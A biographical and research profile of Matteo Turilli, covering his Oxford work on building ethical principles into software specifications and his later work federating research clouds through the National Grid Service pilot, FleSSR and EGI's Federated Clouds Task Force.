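# Matteo Turilli: from information ethics at Oxford to scientific computing

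## Education and posts, 1998 to the present

Matteo Turilli is a computer scientist and an associate professor at IE University in Spain. As a doctoral student at Oxford, he worked on computer ethics, particularly how designers could build ethical principles into software. Since about 2010 he has worked on distributed computing for science, the software that lets researchers run large calculations on clouds and supercomputers.

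Turilli's faculty profile at IE University covers only scientific computing. It lists his interests as parallel and distributed computing and the engineering of cyberinfrastructures (the shared computers, networks and software that research communities depend on), with applications in biology, chemistry and physics. Rutgers University in New Jersey, where he worked from 2013, still lists computer ethics as the last of his four interests.

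### Amsterdam, Padua and Oxford

The earliest dated event in Turilli's record is a 1998 scholarship in logic and philosophy at the University of Amsterdam. Rutgers University calls it an Erasmus Mundus scholarship, which cannot be right. *Decision No 2317/2003/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003), on EUR-Lex, established that programme on 5 December 2003, for the years 2004 to 2008, to support cooperation with countries outside the European Union.

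Turilli most likely held an ordinary Erasmus grant, which helped pay for exchanges between European universities. CORDIS's *Largest participation ever in the ERASMUS programme in 1998-99*, an EU notice, put the number of exchange students that year at over 200,000 and the funding for their grants at 82.7 million ECU (the euro's forerunner), or roughly 400 ECU each. The two names differ by a word, so the mistake is easy to make.

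Turilli received his degree in philosophy from the University of Padua in 2003. Rutgers calls it a *laurea*, and IE University lists his major as logic. Erasmus grants went to students already enrolled at a university, so if he went to Amsterdam on one, he had begun his studies by 1998, presumably at Padua.

Oxford awarded him a doctorate in computer science in 2009. Neither university's profile gives the thesis title or the supervisor's name, and Oxford's thesis archive and library catalogue would be the places to look for both. The thesis was very likely about translating ethical requirements into software specifications, the subject of a talk he gave at Oxford on 27 February 2009, *Ethics and the practice of software design* (Turilli, 2009). In the same year he won a prize for graduate students with work that had nearly the same title.

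There is less evidence about who supervised Turilli. In *Ethical protocols design* (2007), he thanked the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders for "crucial help in developing some of the ideas". Floridi and Sanders had already supervised an Oxford master's project together, on ethics and artificial life, in 2000–01, according to the Oxford University Computing Laboratory's *Information Ethics Group Newsletters Archive*. This makes them plausible supervisors but does not confirm that either supervised him.

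### The two Oxford groups

As a student, Turilli belonged to the Information Ethics Group (IEG), which Floridi led. IEG was a joint venture of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and its Computing Laboratory, as the computer science department was then known. Its subject was the philosophy of information, which the group understood as both the study of what information is, how it moves and how people use it, including the ethics of using it, and the application of methods from computing and information theory to older philosophical problems. Floridi belonged to both departments, joining philosophy in 1990 and computer science in 1999, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Luciano Floridi*.

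How Turilli got from Padua to this group is not documented. He may have held one of the visiting studentships that the IEG ran for Italian graduate students at Lady Margaret Hall, an Oxford college. The Oxford University Computing Laboratory reported that these were in their third year by 2004, but its news from those years does not mention him. Floridi also had a teaching link to Italy, having taught logic at the University of Bari from 2002 to 2008.

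The first firm date is 2005, when Turilli published a paper with Floridi, Gian Maria Greco and Gianluca Paronitti. Two years later, according to the group's newsletter (IEG 2007), he had a journal article out and a talk accepted for a conference in San Diego.

The Oxford e-Research Centre (OeRC) develops computing methods and services for researchers in other subjects, from the physical sciences to the humanities. Oxford opened it in 2006 with Anne Trefethen as founding director. The centre is now part of the university's Department of Engineering Science and has over 50 staff, including research software engineers.

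The IEG asked philosophical questions about information and computing, while the OeRC built what scientists needed. The two had some contact, and Floridi spoke at an OeRC symposium on the digital image in March 2007. A doctoral student in the Computing Laboratory who wrote about ethics could reasonably have had dealings with both.

### Four terms from computing

Turilli uses a few technical ideas in both fields. The most basic is the distributed system, which Turilli defines as a collection of autonomous entities that communicate and coordinate by passing messages. Turilli gives it three characteristics: the parts work at the same time, share no common clock, and can fail independently.

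A bank's cash machines are a familiar example. Each machine serves its own customer and exchanges messages with the computers that hold the accounts, and one can break down while the rest carry on. If a reply fails to arrive, the machine cannot detect whether the account computer has crashed or the message is late, or whether the money has already left the customer's account.

A specification describes what a program must do. Designers write it first and then refine it into the program. Turilli's example is a robot that dispenses drugs in a hospital pharmacy. The hospital starts with a requirement, such as keeping medicines cold, without saying how to meet it. The specification then divides the robot into parts (an unpacking unit, a refrigerator, a labeller, a dispenser) and describes how each behaves. The unpacking unit, for instance, accepts boxes within certain dimensions, reads the information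 on the package, passes it to the unit that manages information, throws the packaging away and sends the medicine on. Engineers choose materials, algorithms and a programming language only after this. The order matters a good deal to someone who wants software to respect an ethical principle, because designers settle the system's behaviour in the specification.

The number of parts a system has depends on the level of abstraction, which is the choice of features to include in a description. An aircraft's autopilot can be described as a single thing that flies the plane or as several interacting processes that each handle a subtask. Both descriptions are correct, but a claim such as "this part controls that operation" can be true in one and meaningless in the other, so anyone making such a claim has to state the level. Floridi and Sanders developed this method, and Turilli adopted it.

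Turilli worked on middleware mainly in his later career. Middleware is software that sits between scientific applications and the computers that run them. Each supercomputer has its own rules for logging in, moving files and waiting in a queue. Middleware handles those rules so that a chemist, for example, does not have to rewrite a simulation for every machine.

### Early scholarships and prizes

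Turilli paid for his Oxford years from several sources. Oxford's e-Horizons Institute gave him a three-year scholarship that began in 2006, and the other sources seem to have been fairly small or short-term.

A PRIN project (PRIN is the Italian state's scheme for research projects of national interest) partly funded Turilli's 2007 paper through the University of Salerno. In his acknowledgements, Turilli also thanked Roberto Cordeschi for "constant support". He had graduated and left the Italian university system four years before the paper came out, but evidently kept his ties to it.

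In 2007 he also won a Lady Margaret Hall Grants and Bursaries Award for research merit. The only evidence for this award is Rutgers University's published list of honours.

Turilli's next award was a one-year scholarship in 2008 from the centre for ethics, business and economics at the Universidade Católica Portuguesa in Lisbon. In October 2007 he had presented a paper at the university's conference on technology, transparency and social responsibility, at the invitation of the centre's director. *The ethics of information transparency* (Turilli and Floridi, 2009) is a later version of that paper. It lists the Lisbon centre as one of Turilli's affiliations, which supports the record of the scholarship.

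The best documented of these honours is the 2009 Brian Michael Goldberg Memorial Award, for "Translating Ethical Requirements into Software Specification". Rutgers attributes the award to the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon University, but the department sponsors it and the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) presents it at its yearly conference. IACAP lists Turilli as the 2009 winner on *The Covey Award*, a page that covers all of the association's prizes.

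The award is open to graduate students worldwide and carries $500, so its value lay in recognition by a small field. Floridi, who led Turilli's research group, was president of IACAP from 2006 to 2010, including when Turilli won the prize. IACAP does not name the judges.

### Posts and their dates

Four profiles describe Turilli's jobs differently. IE University and Rutgers University each publish one. The third is Turilli's own page, *Matteo Turilli*, on the website of RADICAL, Shantenu Jha's laboratory at Rutgers for research on distributed computing. The fourth, also titled *Matteo Turilli*, is on Loop, the academic publisher Frontiers' network for researchers. Only the IE University profile gives dates, so the table below follows it and lists the other evidence beside it.

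| Dates | Post | Institution | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | Research associate | Oxford e-Research Centre | Turilli and Floridi give the affiliation in March 2009 |
| 2011–2013 | Senior research associate | Oxford e-Research Centre | Turilli gives the same title |
| 2012–2013 | Chair, task force on federation of clouds | European Grid Initiative, Amsterdam | Turilli mentions the post, without dates |
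| 2013–2017 | Research associate | RADICAL, Rutgers University | None |
| From 2017, no end date | Assistant research professor | Electrical and computer engineering, Rutgers University | Current on the Rutgers, RADICAL and Loop profiles |
| 2021–2024 | Advanced applications engineer | Brookhaven National Laboratory, New York | Current on the Loop profile |
| 2025–present | Associate professor | IE University, Spain | Absent from the other three profiles |

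The first disagreement is about when Turilli joined the OeRC. IE University says he started there in 2010, but the transparency paper, published online on 10 March 2009, already lists the centre among his affiliations.

An affiliation is not necessarily a job, though. Turilli listed five on that paper: the Computing Laboratory, the OeRC, the IEG, the Lisbon centre, and a research group at the University of Hertfordshire, where Floridi became a professor that year. It is unlikely that all five employed him. But he also thanked the "Oxford e-Science Research Centre", presumably the OeRC under a slightly wrong name, for financial as well as scientific support. Most likely, the centre helped to fund him as a doctoral student and hired him once he had the degree. His connection with it probably began after he finished the 2007 paper, where he listed only the Computing Laboratory and the IEG.

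The sources also disagree about whether he still works at Rutgers, which is harder to settle. Three profiles list him there now, each with a different title: research professor, assistant research professor and assistant professor. None mentions IE University.

Some of these pages have surely not been kept up to date. The newest dated publication on Turilli's RADICAL page is from 2019, and his Loop profile still lists him at Brookhaven, which he left in 2024 according to IE University. The pages are therefore weak evidence of the posts he holds now.

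IE University gives an end date for every other finished post, but only a starting year, 2017, for the assistant research professorship at Rutgers. That could be an oversight, or he could have kept a Rutgers appointment after moving to Spain. He seems to have combined posts before, since his Brookhaven years fall after the start of the Rutgers professorship and Loop lists both as current. The associate professorship in Spain is his best-supported current post, but it is unclear whether he also keeps a position at Rutgers.

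## Research on ethics and software design at Oxford, 2005 to 2012

Turilli's Oxford papers on philosophy and ethics run from a 2005 paper on philosophical method to a 2012 article on internet neutrality. The most original, from 2007, sets out a way to turn ethical principles into software specifications.

### Computing as a method for philosophy

In *How to Do Philosophy Informationally* (2005), Turilli, Gian Maria Greco, Gianluca Paronitti and Luciano Floridi asked what computer science could do for philosophy. They borrowed three methods from it. Floridi and Sanders's Method of Abstraction is the practice of stating the level of a description. Constructionism holds that people can know only what they can build, so a philosopher should test a hypothesis by building a system that embodies it. Minimalism concerns where to start. A footnote, added to satisfy Italian legal requirements, names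 Turilli as the author of the part on Minimalism.

A philosophical question usually depends on other unsolved questions, and an answer is only as strong as its assumptions about them. Turilli therefore recommends starting with a sub-problem that depends on as few others as possible, then studying it with a system that the philosopher can modify, build or simulate, and predict.

His example is visual perception. The standard theory assumes that perceivers have internal representations of the world, which is a disputed idea. The psychologist James Gibson tied perception to action instead, but could not explain how perception goes wrong. Turilli studies that problem with Rodney Brooks's robots, which connect sensing directly to movement and have no internal model of their surroundings. On this account, a robot that runs into a window has made a perceptual error because its action failed.

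This definition wrongly counts a robot with a jammed wheel as misperceiving the room, because it too fails to get around. Still, the example introduces an idea Turilli carried into his ethics, that whoever builds a system knows its rules and can set them. The word for such a builder in the 2005 paper is "demiurge", which Turilli also used for software designers two years later.

The four also held up the Turing test as a model of good method. Alan Turing had replaced the vague question of whether machines can think with a game whose rules fix the level of abstraction. Turilli came back to the test when Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli (2009), in *Turing's imitation game*, evaluated the 2008 Loebner contest, a yearly competition for conversation programs. (Mariarosaria Taddeo is a philosopher who worked with him on several papers.)

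The University of Reading hosted the contest that October. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel-paired imitation game* describes a preliminary phase in which judges talked to one partner at a time and a final in which they compared a program with a person. The winner, Elbot, convinced three of 12 judges that they could be texting with a human, as TechNewsWorld reported in *AI Program Texts Its Way to Turing Test Award*. One of the hosts thought that two of the programs had come very close to passing. Floridi and colleagues were harsher in their subtitle, "still an impossible challenge for all machines and some judges". That verdict is now out of date, since language models have passed tests of this kind.

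### From an ethical principle to a program

In "Ethical protocols design" (2007), Turilli asked what ethics could require of software. He considered organisations such as banks and hospitals, where people and programs work on the same data. Rules of conduct forbid a clerk from passing on a customer's details, but a program that copies those details from one database to another follows no such rule unless a designer builds it in.

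Turilli's Ethical Consistency Problem is how designers can bind an organisation's programs by the same principles that already bind its people, so that what the organisation does as a whole is ethically consistent. His main example is identity theft, which he blames partly on programs that store, copy and exchange personal data with few constraints. He cites an estimate of 27.3 million American victims between 1997 and 2002, from a survey for the US Federal Trade Commission.

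His solution has three steps:

1. Designers translate the principle into an ethical requirement, a condition that applies to every system of the relevant type.
2. They translate the requirement into an ethical protocol, which specifies the operations of one particular system so that they meet the condition.
3. They refine the protocol, together with the rest of the specification, into a working program.

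Turilli uses copyright to show how a principle differs from a requirement. The principle is that the copyright holder may exclude other people from exploiting a work. The requirement is that only the holder controls the operations that exploit it. Turilli then imagines a system that contains himself, the musician Sergio Mendes and Mendes's album *Timeless*. The protocol for that system gives Mendes, and not Turilli, control over receiving money from the album's sales.

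Translating the principle into software makes it much stricter. A person can break a rule and face the consequences, but in software the rule becomes a precondition, and the operation cannot run unless the state of the system satisfies it. Turilli recognises this and says that the principles designers build in therefore need careful analysis.

He introduced the control closure to make "under the holder's control" precise. At a given level of abstraction, the control closure of an operation is "the set of processes whose state variables are needed to perform the operation". State variables are the values that describe a process at a given moment, such as an account balance or a consent setting.

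He illustrates closure with everyday examples. The closure of a written exam contains only the student, because nobody else's state affects the exam. The closure of a lecture contains the teacher and all the students, because the teacher explains while the students listen and ask questions. The closure of cycling has one member when someone rides alone and several when a team rides together, because each rider in a team has to know where the others are.

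The closure also measures how centralised an operation is. Turilli calls an operation fully distributed if every process can perform it alone, and fully centralised if it needs the state of every process in the system. The result depends on the level of abstraction. For example, the closure of delivering a prescription has one member if the designer describes the hospital's pharmacy robot as a single process, and five if the designer describes it as separate units.

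### The camera phone

Turilli tried the method on privacy. He defined the principle as a person's right not to have information extracted from their data without their consent. He wrote of extracting information, where others wrote of access to it, because reading data and learning something from it can each happen without the other. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message has the data but learns nothing. Someone who finds "not A" and "A or B" in a database can infer B without opening the record that contains it.

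The resulting requirement is that a person must belong to the control closure of every operation that extracts information from their data. Turilli also gives a weaker version that covers only "relevant" information. Under this version, a supermarket might need consent to extract a loyalty-card holder's identity but not their shopping habits. How much privacy the customer gets then depends on what counts as relevant, which the method does not help determine.

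He compared three designs for a phone that takes a picture of someone:

| Design | When the user presses the button | Control closure | Meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent phone | The phone saves a picture | {phone, user} | No |
| Noisy phone | The phone makes a sound and saves a picture | {phone, user} | No |
| Consent phone | The phone contacts the subject's privacy device and saves a picture only if its policy is "allow" | {phone, user, subject} | Yes |

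The most useful case is the phone that makes a noise when it takes a picture, as phones sold in Korea and Japan had to. The phone takes the picture whatever the subject does, so the subject has to notice the sound and then object, even though the sound looks like a privacy measure. Comparing the closures shows this, because adding the sound doesn't change them.

The consent phone resembles a system that Iceberg Systems proposed in 2003 for disabling cameras in protected areas. Turilli offers the phone as an illustration, not as a design for a real product.

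### Weaknesses and open questions

The method's main weakness seems to be one Turilli does not discuss: a closure identifies the people whose state matters, but not whether that state should allow or prevent the action. For example, a phone that photographs only people who have refused to be photographed also has to contact the subject's device. Its closure is therefore {phone, user, subject}, and it meets the requirement as he words it.

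His own example contains a less fanciful version of the problem. The protocol saves a picture only if the policy is "allow", so a subject who has done nothing is protected. But he also says that subjects can activate the device only when there is something relevant to photograph, which suggests that an inactive device permits pictures. The first arrangement requires permission, while the second lets people opt out. Both have the same closure, although they would protect very different numbers of people.

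The empty closure causes a similar problem, because it doesn't distinguish operations that can never run from those that always can. Turilli assigns it both to forbidden operations such as killing, whose precondition is always false, and to operations that need no state, such as one that only outputs a constant.

Writing out the precondition solves both problems. Turilli does this in passing for customer data, adding that the customer's consent variable must equal one, which rules out the phone that photographs people who refuse. Writing "false" as the precondition of a forbidden operation would likewise distinguish it from an operation that needs no state.

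Once designers do this, however, the precondition expresses most of the ethical requirement. "Consent equals one" already refers to the customer's state, so the closure follows from it. Designers can still use the closure to reject bad designs quickly, since a system cannot respect a person's choice if that choice has no effect on it, but they need to look more closely at any design that passes.

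Exceptions are harder to deal with. Turilli lists some good uses of camera phones, including a case in which police arrested men because someone had filmed them attacking a man in the street. The consent phone would have let the attackers veto the film. Someone with an ordinary phone can decide that filming matters more than privacy, but the consent phone removes that choice by making consent a precondition.

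Turilli acknowledges the general problem but leaves several questions open. He asks how to decide which principles designers should build into software and which they should leave to people's good will. He also asks when software should be ethically neutral, and whether people should sometimes be neutral while machines are accountable. Finally, he asks whether artificial systems could have some form of morality or moral reasoning. The method does not depend on the answer to this last question, because a phone can check a consent setting without moral understanding.

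In 2011, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson reprinted the paper in *Machine Ethics* (Cambridge University Press) as one of the approaches to the subject.

Within months of the original, Sanders and Turilli (2007) had given a more formal treatment in *Dynamics of Control*, which they presented at a software engineering symposium in Shanghai in June 2007. They defined the "ambit" of an action, which measures how widely a system of agents distributes that action. They also separated the view of the whole system from the view of each agent, and showed how a designer can derive the second from the first in small steps. This would help with ethical requirements, which an organisation sets as a whole but programmers have to implement part by part.

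Turilli and Floridi later cited this work as evidence that control closure could be formalised. The ambit measures distribution regardless of what the action does, so it seems to share the closure's inability to distinguish a phone that complies with a refusal from one that exploits it.

### Transparency as a "pro-ethical condition"

One of the problems behind the 2009 paper on transparency is that outsiders may have no way of knowing that a program respects a principle. Turilli and Floridi use "transparency" to mean an organisation's choice of which information to make accessible. Computer scientists often use the word in nearly the opposite sense, calling a process transparent when users do not notice it.

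They argue that transparency is a "pro-ethical condition" and not an ethical principle. It can support or damage ethical principles, depending on what an organisation discloses, and it has two relations to them:

- **Dependence.** Some principles need information. Safety is one, and the paper cites Ford's 2001 recall of 13 million Firestone tyres that were prone to blow out. Accountability and informed consent are others.
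- **Regulation.** Some principles, such as privacy, anonymity and copyright, restrict the flow of information. Transparency supports these by telling people what the restrictions are, as a consent form does.

Disclosure can also cause harm. Opening medical records may help research that saves lives but also expose patients to fraud. The partial and false information that Enron released undermined accountability. Turilli and Floridi conclude that neither full disclosure nor complete secrecy is a safe policy, and that organisations have to judge case by case.

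Part of their argument is that disclosure can be ethically neutral, as when a computer tells its user that an email has arrived. This point is weak on its own, because telling a stranger the correct time is also morally trivial, yet few people would conclude that honesty is not a principle. Their other examples support the argument better, because in them the value of disclosure always comes from something else, such as safety or accountability.

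They propose that organisations should disclose how they produced information as well as the information itself. People and programs produce information by selecting, correlating and interpreting data, and they can do each of these fairly or unfairly. Without some account of that process, readers of a financial statement can hardly tell whether it came from an ethical practice. For example, the auditor Andersen produced results from Enron's financial data that were perfectly comprehensible but untrue.

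When software does part of the work, an organisation has to explain what its programs do as well as describe its staff's procedures. Turilli and Floridi return to control closure for this. If a specification stated the preconditions of each operation, outsiders could compare them with the organisation's declared principles. Publishing the closures alone would not be enough, as the camera phone example shows. A company that falsifies its accounts could also falsify the description of its methods, so the proposal works best where someone independent can inspect the system.

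Later work on AI has drawn on the paper. Hayes (2020), in *An ethical intuitionist account of transparency of algorithms and its gradations*, builds on its treatment of conflicts between transparency and other principles, and examines transparency in policing and the courts. One of his examples is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend, and whose owner keeps much about it secret. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly rated 44.9% of the Black defendants and 23.5% of the white ones as higher risk.

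Hayes rejects the paper's main conclusion. He holds that transparency is an ethical principle that follows from broader duties, such as justice and beneficence, and ultimately from the value of knowledge. He thinks other duties can override it but never remove it.

The two positions are closer than they sound, since both allow secrecy for a good reason. Hayes holds that a police force must always justify hiding an algorithm, while Turilli and Floridi require a justification only if the secrecy affects some other principle. In policing it nearly always will, so the disagreement matters most in cases where little is at stake.

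Hayes also points out that machine-learning systems can be incomprehensible even to experts, which is a more serious problem for Turilli's method. Turilli assumed a designer who specifies each operation and knows its preconditions, but a system that has learned its behaviour from data may have no such specification to publish.

### Trust and neutrality on the internet

Turilli wrote two further papers with Taddeo and Antonino Vaccaro, of IESE Business School in Spain. Both test a common belief about the internet.

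In *The case of on-line trust*, a paper from about 2010, Turilli, Vaccaro and Taddeo argue that trust needs neither a shared cultural and institutional background nor certainty about who the other person is. They are responding to people who think it needs both, and who conclude that strangers cannot really trust each other online.

They argue against the first condition using a survey of Japanese and American citizens by Toshio Yamagishi and Masako Kikuchi, who distinguish trust from assurance. People have assurance when they know that the other side has an incentive to behave well, and trust when they judge the other side to be trustworthy. The survey found more trust in the United States, where society is less structured and punishment for unfair behaviour less certain, so trust can grow out of uncertainty.

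Turilli and his co-authors challenge the second condition with an imagined case of two eighteenth-century rice traders who know each other only by letter. After years of good dealings, one ships before payment and the other pays without checking the rice. An online identity can support the same kind of trust if it lasts and carries a record of past conduct, as an eBay seller's account does.

The reply to the identity objection is convincing, but the eBay example fits their distinction between trust and assurance badly. A seller with a good rating has a strong incentive to protect it, and a buyer who relies on that incentive has assurance. Some of what they count as online trust is therefore probably assurance.

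Turilli, Vaccaro and Taddeo (2012), in *Internet Neutrality*, argue against the second belief, that a neutral internet, one that treats all traffic alike, is necessarily fair. If a network handles data in order of arrival, video calls suffer from delays that email users would never notice. A few people who share large files can also use up most of the capacity and slow the connection for everyone else.

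They propose a principle of Information Diversity in place of neutrality. Under this principle, every type of "informational entity", from a website to an application, has an initial right to exist and flourish online, and the variety of types deserves protection. An entity that harms the rest, such as a computer virus, loses that right. The principle is part of Floridi's Information Ethics, which treats the destruction or impoverishment of information as a wrong. Neutrality becomes a tool to use where it makes a particular situation fairer without reducing overall diversity.

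In another paper, Turilli, Vaccaro and Floridi called network neutrality "not an ethical principle per se". Turilli and Floridi had made a similar argument about transparency.

Under the principle, a provider that sells internet calls may not slow down a competitor's calls, but it may slow down calls or file sharing that congest the network. Turilli and colleagues also approve of the American provider Comcast's decision to stop targeting file-sharing applications as a class and target the heaviest users instead.

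These verdicts are sensible but would be hard to enforce. Slowing a competitor's calls is fair if the network is congested and unfair if the provider is protecting its own sales. The provider usually has the best evidence of which reason applies. A strict neutrality rule is cruder, but a regulator can check whether a provider has followed it.

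## Cloud computing for researchers at Oxford, 2006 to 2013

Turilli's earliest documented link with scientific computing was through the Oxford e-Social Science Project, which studied the ethical, legal and institutional issues raised by the use of computing grids in science. His three-year e-Horizons scholarship of 2006 was for this project, according to Rutgers University. The project ran from October 2005 to October 2008, and its team of social scientists, lawyers and computer scientists compared case studies of research projects that used such grids. The University of Oxford's *Oxford eSocial Science Project* lists issues including confidentiality, ownership of intellectual property, accountability and trust between distant collaborators.

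Turilli was writing about several of these subjects at the time, but what he did for the project is unclear. Its web page names only Grace Eden, and his main examples in those years were banks, hospitals and camera phones, not grids.

### Grids, clouds and the UK pilot

A computing grid connects the computers of many institutions, so that a researcher can send a calculation, or job, to any of them. The job has to work with the operating system and software on the computer that runs it, and it stops when the calculation is done.

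A cloud instead offers virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run as programs on real ones. Several can share the same hardware. The researcher starts a virtual machine from an image, a saved copy of an operating system and the programs the work needs. The machine can then run for months, for example to host a database that colleagues consult. A cloud that supplies machines, storage and networks, and leaves the software to the user, is usually called "infrastructure as a service".

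The UK's National Grid Service, which provided computing for academic research, ran a two-year pilot to find out whether it should also offer cloud computing. Turilli worked on it with David Wallom, also at Oxford, and with Steve Thorn and David Fergusson of the University of Edinburgh. The pilot ended in spring 2011 and had the equivalent of 1.25 full-time staff. The team ran clouds at both universities using Eucalyptus, an open-source program. They wanted to learn from users across academia, not only those with heavy calculations (Fergusson, Wallom and colleagues, 2011).

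The users included physicists, ecologists, mathematicians and social scientists. An Edinburgh or Oxford cloud might serve the particle physics experiment ATLAS, a master's course in scientific computing or a library of geographic data.

In *The National Grid Service Cloud Pilot*, Thorn, Turilli and colleagues concluded that academics were interested enough in clouds and that clouds suited their work, but that clouds were not easy to use. The first conclusion is probably the weakest, because people who try out a pilot cloud are likely to be interested in clouds already.

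The team had to assemble, house, cool and repair the hardware, and found Eucalyptus unstable. Network traffic and data caused bottlenecks, and accounting and quotas were also problems. Users needed good virtual machine images, training and support. The team still planned to keep the clouds running and to work towards a federated cloud with more institutions.

### A broker between clouds

Turilli was already helping to build a small federation in the Flexible Services for the Support of Research (FleSSR) project. The project had six academic and industrial partners and three clouds, at Oxford, Reading and Eduserv, a computing services provider with a data centre in Swindon.

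In October 2010 Turilli led the installation of Eucalyptus at a data centre in Swindon, according to the project's blog, FleSSR (2010). The data centre also hosted sensitive services, so the team had to put the cloud on a separate network behind a firewall. As a result, the computers that would run the virtual machines had no route to the internet and could not download software patches. The team sent these computers' requests through a proxy on the machine that controlled the cloud.

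Turilli, Wallom and colleagues published the resulting paper, *Flexible services for the support of research*, in January 2013. They start from the fact that corporations invented cloud computing for large collections of machines under their direct control. Universities have fewer machines, spread over many sites and owners. The paper looks at how universities can still offer storage on demand, and how a researcher can use several clouds when one is too small.

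Their answer is a broker, a layer of software between users and clouds. The user asks the broker for machines or storage, and the broker deals with the separate clouds. For example, a researcher at Reading whose local cloud is full could start more machines at Oxford. The broker also applies each institution's policies and gathers the accounting and monitoring data in one place. The clouds stay largely independent, so the federation is loose.

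FleSSR tried this for storing research data and for software development, where a programmer who wants to compile the same code on several operating systems needs a virtual machine for each.

Turilli and his co-authors say that users can reach large amounts of data without copying them between clouds. This helps researchers who mainly want to read or store data, but the data still have to travel over the network for calculations at another site. In September 2013, Wallom warned in *EGI FedCloud; Connecting Researchers to Clouds*, a set of slides about the later European federation, that using several clouds meant moving data several times, and called data the biggest challenge.

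According to the same slides, another drawback of the loose arrangement was that one person might receive several invoices. A FleSSR user could have several identities, and the project accounted for each one separately.

### Why European clouds were hard to combine

The European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), also called the European Grid Initiative, faced the same problem on a much larger scale. It coordinated more than 300 computing centres, which served 21,000 researchers and ran 1.2 million jobs a day. Many of the centres were setting up their own clouds. In September 2011 EGI started a Federated Clouds Task Force, chaired by Turilli, to join these clouds.

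The centres had chosen different cloud platforms, the software that turns a group of computers into a cloud, with OpenNebula and OpenStack among the main ones. Each platform had its own commands for actions such as starting a virtual machine, so a program written for one would not work with another. The platforms also used different software to run the virtual machines, and an image prepared for one cloud might fail on another.

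López García, Fernández del Castillo and Orviz Fernández (2017) also describe some less obvious obstacles in *Standards for enabling heterogeneous IaaS cloud federations*. Users needed separate credentials for each provider and had no uniform way to find out what each one offered, and providers recorded usage in incompatible formats. Some platforms could already federate, but only with other installations of the same platform.

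One possible solution was for every platform to copy Amazon's interface, as several already did. López García and colleagues object that Amazon could change it without notice and leave everyone else to catch up. They had funding from the EGI project that chose open standards, so they were not neutral, but their objection applies to any interface that one company controls.

### The task force's model

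The task force chose what Turilli, in *The EGI pan-European Federation of Clouds*, called a "light-weight" model. Each provider kept its own platform, and decided how much of its cloud to share and under what security rules. In return, it had to support a set of common interfaces and services:

| Part | Purpose | Standard or software |
|---|---|---|
| Machine management | Start and control virtual machines, storage and networks | Open Cloud Computing Interface (OCCI) |
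| Data management | Move data to and from virtual machines and data stores | Cloud Data Management Interface (CDMI) |
| Information | Show what each cloud offers | GLUE2, a common format for describing resources |
| Monitoring | Check that each cloud's interfaces are available | Nagios |
| Accounting | Collect records of use from every provider | An extended version of the Usage Record format |
| Marketplace | Advertise the available images | A catalogue of descriptions, which providers can endorse |

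FleSSR did the translation in a broker, whereas EGI's model did it at each provider. A broker must support every cloud's interface, but the clouds don't have to change. Under EGI's model, each provider had to install and maintain an OCCI server, but any program that used OCCI could then work with all of them.

One of the planned uses was training in Gromacs, a program that structural biologists use to simulate molecules. A biologist preparing a course would go through roughly these steps:

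1. She looks in the Marketplace for an image that already contains Gromacs.
2. She consults the information system, which regularly collects a description from each provider's server, and picks a cloud with suitable machines.
3. She types a command on her own computer. The client program sends it to the provider as an OCCI request, with a digital certificate that identifies her.
4. The provider's OCCI server translates the request into the commands of its own platform, which starts the virtual machine if local policy allows it.
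5. She copies the course data to the machine through CDMI, if the provider offers it. (A provider could join without it.)
6. The provider sends a record of her use to EGI's central accounting server.

If the first cloud had too few machines for her class, she could send the same command to another provider, even one that ran a different platform. She would have to choose that provider herself, because the task force was still evaluating brokers in late 2012.

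Turilli wrote that the client let people use several providers "with a high degree of transparency". He meant transparency in the computing sense, that users would hardly notice the differences between clouds.

EGI's *Fedcloud-tf:FederatedCloudsTaskForce* explains that the task force designed the federation one scenario at a time. For each scenario, such as accounting across providers, a working group defined what the federation had to do, then looked for a standard, and then for software. Turilli's method for ethical protocols has a similar order, from requirement to specification to program. But careful engineers often work this way, so the similarity is weak evidence that his philosophy influenced the design. His abstract and slides on the federation do not mention control closure, although a system that leaves each provider in charge would have been a natural place to apply it.

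Turilli was still interested in ethics in September 2012, when he spoke about the federation's architecture at an EGI conference. His biography for the talk (Turilli, 2012, in *EGI FedCloud Architecture*) lists his interests as parallel and distributed computing and software design, "specifically as it relates to ethical requirements and the concept of design".

### The test bed in October 2012

After a year, the test bed contained nine clouds run by seven providers, and four more providers were joining. Turilli and Collier (2012) reported these figures in *One year of The EGI Federated Clouds Task Force*, at a workshop in Beijing. The task force had 17 member providers, fewer than half of which had connected a cloud. OpenNebula was the most common platform among the members, with eight installations to OpenStack's four.

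Some of the services were also unfinished. For example, Nagios could check whether a cloud's management interfaces were available, but the tests for the other services were still in development.

The planned uses went well beyond the natural sciences. Linguists wanted to run BNCweb, which searches a collection of 100 million English words. Another plan was to analyse a database of 1.6 million scores for a music project called Peachnote. Ecologists and astronomers also had proposals.

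In their slides, Turilli and Collier counted 66 people from 26 institutions in 15 countries. Turilli's abstract on the pan-European federation, also from 2012, lists 25 institutions in 16 countries. It also lists 18 providers and eight user communities, compared with 17 and six in the slides. Growth alone cannot explain the differences, because the abstract lists more countries but fewer institutions. Either some members left while others joined, or membership was counted differently in the two documents. The differences are too small to affect a general description of the federation.

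### From Turilli to Wallom

Turilli was chair of EGI's FedCloud task force by 13 September 2011, when *TF FedCloud 20110913 Minutes V1* (2011) lists him as "Task Force Chair". The task force began that month, so he was probably its first chair. IE University dates his time as chair to 2012–2013, perhaps because the task force became an official part of EGI's main project, EGI-InSPIRE, on 1 May 2012.

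The minutes also record Turilli's worry that there was no concrete roadmap. Steven Newhouse of EGI pointed him to six use cases from an earlier workshop, and the group agreed that these formed an implicit roadmap because each built on the one before. Newhouse wanted quick results and described the deadline as "yesterday".

The date Wallom took over is less clear. Turilli was chair in October 2012, and he demonstrated the test bed in Manchester on 9 April 2013 (Turilli, *Demonstration of the Federated Clouds Task Force test bed and services*, 2013). EGI's *FedClouds QR13* (2013) lists Wallom as Oxford's contact for the quarter from May to July. His slides on the state of the federation in September 2013 identify him as chair.

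The handover therefore most likely took place between April and September 2013, around the time Turilli moved to Rutgers. He kept his ties for a while afterwards. Wallom's slides still list him in the demonstration team and his new laboratory, RADICAL, among the members.

### What became of the federation

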